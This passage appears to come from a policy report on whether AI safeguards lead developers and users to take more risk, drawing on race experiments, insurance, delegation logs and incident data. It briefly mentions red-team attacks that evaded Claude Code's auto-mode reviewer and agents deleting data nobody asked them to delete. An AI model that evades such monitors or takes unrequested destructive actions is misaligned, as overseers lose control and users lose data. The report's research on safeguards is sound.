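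The rules of the game help to explain why high risk deterred so few people. In a nine-round game against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice is enough to win. Even in the 90 per cent group, that choice carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. It earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout and sharing the prize. A small risk can also win the whole prize in a real race where being slightly ahead decides who gets the customers.

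Players were also much more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had done so in the previous round. This fits Amodei's remark that an enforceable agreement to pause would be hard to reach, because each company would have to trust the others not to move first. The researchers present this pattern as an association because they found it after their planned tests had failed, and because a player's choice depends on the whole history of the game. A player who expects an aggressive rival, for example, may choose unsafe development whatever the rival did in the previous round.

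The comparison between the two planned groups shows no sign that lower risk leads to more unsafe behaviour. But the researchers ran the groups in different months and with different mixes of nationalities, so the comparison cannot cleanly isolate the effect of risk. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a real AI accident could hurt others. If real competitors respond as little to their own risk as these players did, raising the penalty for an accident will do little to slow the race.

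### Insurance for AI developers

Insurance reduces a developer's own financial risk without by itself making the technology safer. The bank cases suggest that this could make AI companies less careful. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the result depends on what the insurer does. A policy reduces the money a customer loses by being careless, but the insurer can also charge risky customers more, monitor them, leave them to pay part of the loss, or refuse to cover them. If these measures more than offset the carelessness that the policy encourages, the customer is safer than it would be without insurance.

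Trout thinks the potential is large for AI developers because they do not bear the full risk today. A company cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to lose only $0.1 billion. If a safeguard halves the chance of disaster, the developer saves $0.05 billion a year.

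If the law required the company to insure the whole $100 billion at a fair price, the company would pay $1 billion a year. The same safeguard would then save it $0.5 billion a year, giving it ten times as much reason to adopt the safeguard. Insurance reduces moral hazard in this case because outsiders would otherwise bear most of the loss.

A lower premium can still lead the developer to take more risk. Suppose it adopts the safeguard and then deploys the system so widely that the chance of disaster returns to 1 per cent. A fair premium would rise back to $1 billion, so the developer would pay for the expansion. An insurer that considered only the safeguard would keep charging $0.5 billion, and the developer would pay nothing extra. Trout distinguishes the care a company takes from how much of the activity it carries out, and notes that insurers often find care harder to assess. Premiums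 for AI need to reflect both.

Critics doubt that insurers will do this work. Trout reports their examples of insurers that set prices too low to win customers, failed to coordinate, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. American deposit insurance was also priced too low between 1996 and 2006, when most banks paid nothing for it. Disasters are rare, so insurers have few past losses to base prices on, and AI systems change within months.

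Trout proposes a law that would lead the main AI developers to share one specialised insurer, ideally one they own together, for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. A single insurer would not have to cut prices to keep its customers. But under joint ownership the insurer would have to restrain its own owners, so the plan works only if each developer cares more about not paying for the others' disasters than about avoiding monitoring.

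Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and the company has an interest in the conclusion but did not fund the research. The evidence comes from other industries and economic theory, so it supports predictions about how AI developers would respond to insurance but does not show how they have responded. A before-and-after comparison would require data on developers that bought cover for large losses at different times, including what they released and how cautiously they tested it.

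## What evidence could show that safer AI expands risky use?

Risky use of AI may grow after a company adds a safeguard, but it was often growing already. To show that the safeguard caused some of the growth, a researcher has to estimate how much risky use there would have been without it. Most of the current evidence consists of company announcements and usage records, which do not contain that estimate.

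### Four hypotheses

Suppose that, without a safeguard, an organisation would use an AI system in risky ways 100 times, causing an average of one unit of harm each time. Tests suggest that the safeguard will cut harm per use to 0.7. If nobody changes their behaviour, total harm falls from 100 to 70. People can cancel that gain by using the system more, taking less care with each use, or both. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts if people only use the system more or only take less care.

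| Hypothesis | Risky uses, if people only use it more | Harm per use, if people only take less care | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 100 | 0.7 | 70 |
| Partial offset | 101 to 142 | Between 0.7 and 1.0 | Between 70 and 100 |
| Full offset | About 143 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Backfire | More than 143 | More than 1.0 | More than 100 |

A company could truthfully report that use has not grown and that its safeguard prevents 30 per cent of the harm in tests, even though total harm has not changed. A study therefore has to measure both the number of uses and the harm each one does in practice.

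People might also respond to a safeguard by taking more care, which would push total harm below 70. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested prompts that warn people about risks such as overconfidence and flattery while they use a chatbot. After two weeks, 38 of 45 participants said they had become more cautious but still found AI useful. Hidden filters may not have the same effect as visible warnings, and participants may not behave as they report. Still, a study should allow for a negative offset.

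Researchers also need a fixed definition of risky use. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) suggests putting every question in the same form: among a given group with a given opportunity for harm, how many harmful events happen in a given period? For example, of the coding sessions each month in which an agent could change a live database, in how many did it delete data that nobody had asked it to delete? The number of sessions in which the agent could change the database is the number of risky uses, and the deletions are the harm.

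### What else changes at the same time

Safeguards rarely change alone. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a second AI system reviews the agent's actions, would become the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans a week later. The same day, it stopped charging those customers for the reviewer's extra computing (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). It was also promoting models designed to work unattended for hours, and OpenAI had updated a similar reviewer in its coding tool the week before. If customers then gave Claude Code more risky work, the cause could be the safeguard, the lower price, the better models or a rival's product.

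The effects of safeguards are especially hard to separate from those of capability, because developers often release new safeguards together with new models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. A more capable model attracts more work regardless of its safeguards, and may do more damage when it fails. Causation can also run the other way. A company that already plans a riskier release may add safeguards to make it acceptable, much as people wear seat belts on dangerous roads.

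Competition can raise risky use even when safety stays the same, as it appeared to do in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Two companies that adopt similar safeguards in the same month might both speed up because each is responding to the other.

Growing demand can make a safeguard look as though it has backfired. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of conversations Americans had with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The failure rate therefore fell from 60 to 33 per cent while the number of failures rose by two-thirds. If all the growth in conversations were attributed to better safeguards, the added failures would equal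 250 per cent of those the lower failure rate would have prevented at 2024 usage.

That calculation would be wrong. ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled during 2024, so the sharp improvement in OpenAI's answers in August 2025 cannot have caused that growth. Mengesha and colleagues also estimated the number of conversations by assuming that a fixed share of users has them each week, so their figures cannot show whether each user confided in chatbots more often once the answers became safer.

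The response may also come late. A programmer can switch off approval requests within minutes, but a developer may need months to train a more capable model, and a regulator may take years to widen what it permits.

### A comparison worked through

Suppose that 20 organisations adopt a safeguard for their AI agents and 20 similar organisations do not. In the year before, each group had 100 risky uses, and each use did one unit of harm. A year later, the adopters have 160 risky uses and the others have 130. Harm per use has fallen to 0.7 among the adopters and stayed at 1.0 among the others.

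The other group suggests that, without the safeguard, the adopters would have reached 130 risky uses and 130 units of harm. They instead reached 160 risky uses at 0.7 units each, or 112 units, so the safeguard reduced harm by 18 units. The adopters' total harm still rose from 100 units, which would look like a backfire without the other group for comparison.

If the adopters had stopped at 130 risky uses, total harm would have been 91 units (130 × 0.7), a reduction of 39. The 30 added uses did 21 units of harm, which offset 54 per cent of that reduction. The offset would have been complete at about 186 risky uses (130 ÷ 0.7).

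Nobody can observe what the adopters would have done without the safeguard, and the answer changes a good deal with the assumption.

| Assumption | Harm without the safeguard | Expected saving | Share of saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters would have had 130 uses | 130 | 39 | 54 per cent |
| Adopters would have had 145 uses | 145 | 43.5 | 24 per cent |
| Adopters would have had 115 uses | 115 | 34.5 | 91 per cent |
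| 130 uses, but harm per use would have fallen to 0.9 anyway | 117 | 26 | 81 per cent |
| 130 uses, but tests had promised a harm per use of 0.5 | 130 | 65 | 72 per cent |

The figure of 145 would be right if the keenest organisations adopted the safeguard first and were already growing faster. The figure of 115 would be right if the other group expanded partly to keep up with the adopters, because some of its growth would then be an effect of the safeguard. In the last row, the adopters lose 26 units of the saving by taking less care and 21 by adding uses. Treating 0.7 as the safeguard's full effect would miss the 26 units lost to reduced care.

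If each unit of harm is one incident, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 112 and 130 about a quarter of the time. A study would need about six times as many incidents to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Near misses happen more often than accidents, so counting them would help. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) notes that aviation programmes record near misses and argues that systems of AI agents need something similar. Commands that a safeguard blocks could be counted as near misses, but their number also rises when the safeguard becomes more sensitive. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode and Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The stronger version would block about 6 per cent more of the same attacks, even if nobody's behaviour changed.

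### Staggered rollouts

A company that gives a safeguard to some customers before others creates a comparison like the one above. Auto mode became the default on Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. Anthropic planned to extend it within about a month to Enterprise customers and to customers who use Claude through its API or a cloud provider. A researcher with weekly counts of risky sessions on each plan could check whether the counts rose faster on Team plans than on Enterprise plans after 14 August.

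Enterprise customers differ from smaller teams, and their administrators could already switch auto mode on. A gap of a few weeks is also too short to capture slow responses, such as a firm reorganising its work around unattended agents. Once every plan has the safeguard, no comparison group remains.

Anthropic's published figures allow a rough estimate. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June, serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode and 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval. Among Team and Enterprise adopters, auto mode users also produced about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. At face value, 1.25 times the work at 0.38 times the harm rate would bring total harm to 0.48 times its old level, so the extra work would offset about 15 per cent of the reduction that the lower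 rate would otherwise bring.

The estimate is unreliable because customers chose their own mode, and the most productive teams may have chosen auto mode first. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure risky use, and the harm figures cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as other sessions, auto mode would have had more harm per session.

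Random assignment would solve most of these problems. Anthropic could have randomly chosen which Team customers switched in August and which in November, as researchers in the London Taser trial did with shifts. Price cuts, new models and rivals' products would then have affected both groups alike. Anthropic would have had to randomise whole organisations, because colleagues share code and habits. The analysis would also have to include customers who turned the safeguard off, because they differ from those who keep it. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were already starting with permission checks bypassed.

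Randomly choosing which customers get the safeguard first would leave others without it for a few months, but so would any staggered rollout. The trial's main limit is that it measures only how customers respond. If the safeguard's success led Anthropic to release a riskier model, both groups would receive that model and the trial would show no difference between them.

### Cut-offs in risk thresholds

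OpenAI's framework could help test whether safeguards lead the company to deploy models more widely. A model that reaches the framework's High threshold needs safeguards before release, and models just above and just below the threshold may be almost equally capable. If OpenAI deploys the model above the threshold more widely, the safeguards are a more likely reason than capability. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

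Comparing models just above and just below a safety threshold would require a numerical score for each model, a fixed threshold, and dozens of models near it. A developer releases only a few leading models a year, and its staff judge where each one falls. OpenAI classified Astra after saying that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, which is a judgment rather than a numerical score. A company can also adjust its tests or its threshold to put a model on the side it prefers. The models just below the threshold would then be the ones it most wanted to release without extra safeguards.

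Researchers could also study cut-offs that apply to customers. Auto mode goes back to asking for manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Researchers could compare how many risky commands followed in sessions that had just reached 20 blocks and in sessions that stopped at 19. This would show how people behave when they lose a safeguard, but only in sessions that were already going badly. Users who knew the rule might also start a new session to avoid it.

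### Telling people how safe a system is

People respond to how safe they believe a system is, so researchers can vary what people are told without changing the system. For example, a bank could give 2,200 employees the same AI agent and tell a randomly chosen half, accurately, how often its safeguard blocks dangerous actions. It could then compare how many sensitive tasks each half gives the agent and how often they check the results. If 20 per cent of employees would normally let the agent work without approval, a study of this size would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 25 per cent.

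Some evidence suggests that people adjust to bad news. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users became less willing to grant an agent permissions when it made mistakes. Good news may have a weaker effect.

The study could overstate or understate the effect. Employees may react to a striking figure for a week and then forget it, so a short study would exaggerate the response. But months of working with an agent that never causes trouble may persuade people more than any figure, and a study of written information would miss that. Employees in the two halves would also talk to each other, which would shrink the difference between the halves.

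### Delegation logs

Logs of what people let AI agents do record behaviour rather than stated intentions. For a February 2026 study, Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions that agents had taken through its programming interface. Claude scored each from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent was working. People appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the actions, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in the most complex tasks (67 per cent) than in the simplest (87 per cent).

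If a company repeated this scoring before and after each new safeguard, it could see whether riskier tasks moved towards greater autonomy. It would have to keep the scoring method fixed, because a newer version of Claude might score the same action differently. Anthropic also could not tell whether some actions, such as financial trades, were real or simulated, or whether its customers later checked the work in their own systems.

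The logs should track the same users over time. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and its longest stretches of unattended work became somewhat shorter. New users could have caused the decrease even if existing users had not changed their habits.

Delegation was also rising before auto mode became the default. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At that rate, it would have been close to 60 per cent by mid-August without any new safeguard. Anyone who measured auto mode's effect by comparing June with September would therefore include growth that was already under way.

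Logs do not record why people delegate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely they watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt and how much they trusted the agent, but also on time and fatigue. A programmer who stops reading an agent's requests because they are tired is not taking more risk in response to a safeguard.

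Fatigue can greatly reduce checking. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers and slipped one dangerous command into each session's approval requests. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers knew someone was evaluating them and were not working on their own code, so programmers with more to lose might be more careful. Asking a random sample of users why they had stopped checking would help distinguish fatigue from trust.

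*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* argues that tools for undoing an agent's mistakes let agents guess and fail more often, so the developer gains speed while someone else bears the computing costs and risk. If so, failed actions per task should rise after a team installs such a tool. The paper offers no measurements, but companies that run these systems could check their own logs.

### Experiments with managers and officials

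Someone usually decides whether an organisation will use an AI system, and for what, before any employee can delegate work to it. To study these decisions, researchers could show 300 hospital managers the same 20 proposals for using AI, from appointment reminders to drug doses. They would tell some managers that a safeguard catches 70 per cent of serious errors and others that it catches 80 per cent, then record which proposals each manager approved and where they required a human check. Because the researchers would set the harm that each proposal could do, they could calculate the total harm.

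An experiment can rule out backfire by design if it improves the safeguard too much for the number of proposals on offer. Suppose a manager would approve eight equally dangerous proposals with a safeguard that catches 70 per cent of errors. A safeguard that catches 80 per cent lets through two-thirds as many errors, so total harm rises only if the manager approves more than 12 proposals. One that catches 95 per cent lets through a sixth as many, so the manager would have to approve more than 48, which is impossible with a list of 20.

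*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) has a useful study design. Every participant supervised the same simulated day of an agent's work, in which 7 of 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. One group approved each action, a second had an AI reviewer decide some of them, and a third set standing rules in advance. The researchers fixed the reviewer's decisions before the study so that no participant got a better reviewer by luck.

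A study of companies would also need participants who compete with each other, and an accident should cost other participants money as well as the one who caused it. Recruiting the real decision-makers is worth the expense, because military officers and members of the public answered differently in Lin-Greenberg's drone experiment.

Even real managers may choose more cautiously in a study than they would at work with a deadline and a budget. Most also make such decisions in committees, where a lawyer or an insurer can stop a proposal. Researchers could check the results by asking the same organisations a year later what they had deployed.

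### Which data exist?

Incident reports are easy to find but hard to interpret. According to Booth (2026, *TIME*), incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 passed the total for 2024. The database relies on media reports, so journalists' interest affects the count. According to MIT, an AI system has sorted the incidents by severity and by the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. Researchers can use this to compare harm across risk classes, but it doesn't include the number of uses in each class.

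Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of data on total AI use the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Driverless cars are the exception, because companies and regulators count miles as well as crashes. In recruitment, nobody counts the hiring decisions that AI affects. In health care, a hospital could count every output of an AI model, every clinical decision it informed, or every patient visit in which it was running. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the injury rate would vary greatly depending on which of these the hospital counted. Any of them could be used to measure an offset if the hospital counted the same thing before and after the safeguard, but results from different hospitals would be comparable only if they all made the same choice.

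The US government's 2025 inventory of its own AI uses has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, 445 of them "high-impact", according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The magazine reports growth of 105 per cent from 1,757 entries in 2024, but PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives a 2024 total of 2,133, which would make the growth 69 per cent. Asked whether better reporting or new uses explained the rise, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that it was "probably both and also NASA", whose list had grown sharply.

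The inventory leaves out the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security uses, including many of the most dangerous. Each entry is also a type of use, so a chatbot that answers a million questions counts once. The information on waivers, which the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to provide, may be the inventory's most useful feature for studying compensation. A waiver lets an agency set aside a required risk practice, so a dated list of waivers would show where officials chose to proceed without a safeguard.

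The best new source of evidence about developers is California's law on advanced AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025). It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their safety framework, and to publish and justify any material change to it within 30 days. With each new or substantially modified model, they must also publish the release date, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a summary of their risk assessments. Researchers can therefore see when a company's rules changed and what it permitted afterwards. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it excludes capable models trained with less.

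The law's incident reports will be less useful. Developers must report a critical incident within 15 days, but they do not have to say how many people were using the model or for what. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and harm on a catastrophic scale, so an incident in which an agent wiped a customer's database would not normally qualify. The public cannot request the reports, but the state must produce an anonymised annual summary from 1 January 2027. Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no incident reports filed so far.

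New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU requires reports of serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody is required to combine or publish them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's law as a way of producing evidence for later rules, and says the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

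On 18 November 2026 California's governor released proposals for wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout a model's development and use. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) does not list usage counts among them. Independent tests would give better estimates of harm per use, but calculating total harm would also require counts of use.

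None of the California rules makes a company record why it released a model, or what it would have released without a safeguard. A company could provide this evidence by writing two plans before it sees a safeguard's test results, one for a pass and one for a failure. In each plan, it would state which model it would release, to whom and with what restrictions. The difference between the plans is the company's forecast of how it will respond to the results. An outside body could hold the plans until after the release and compare them with what happened. Companies might write cautious plans if they expected publication, but a forecast is harder to adjust than an explanation written afterwards.
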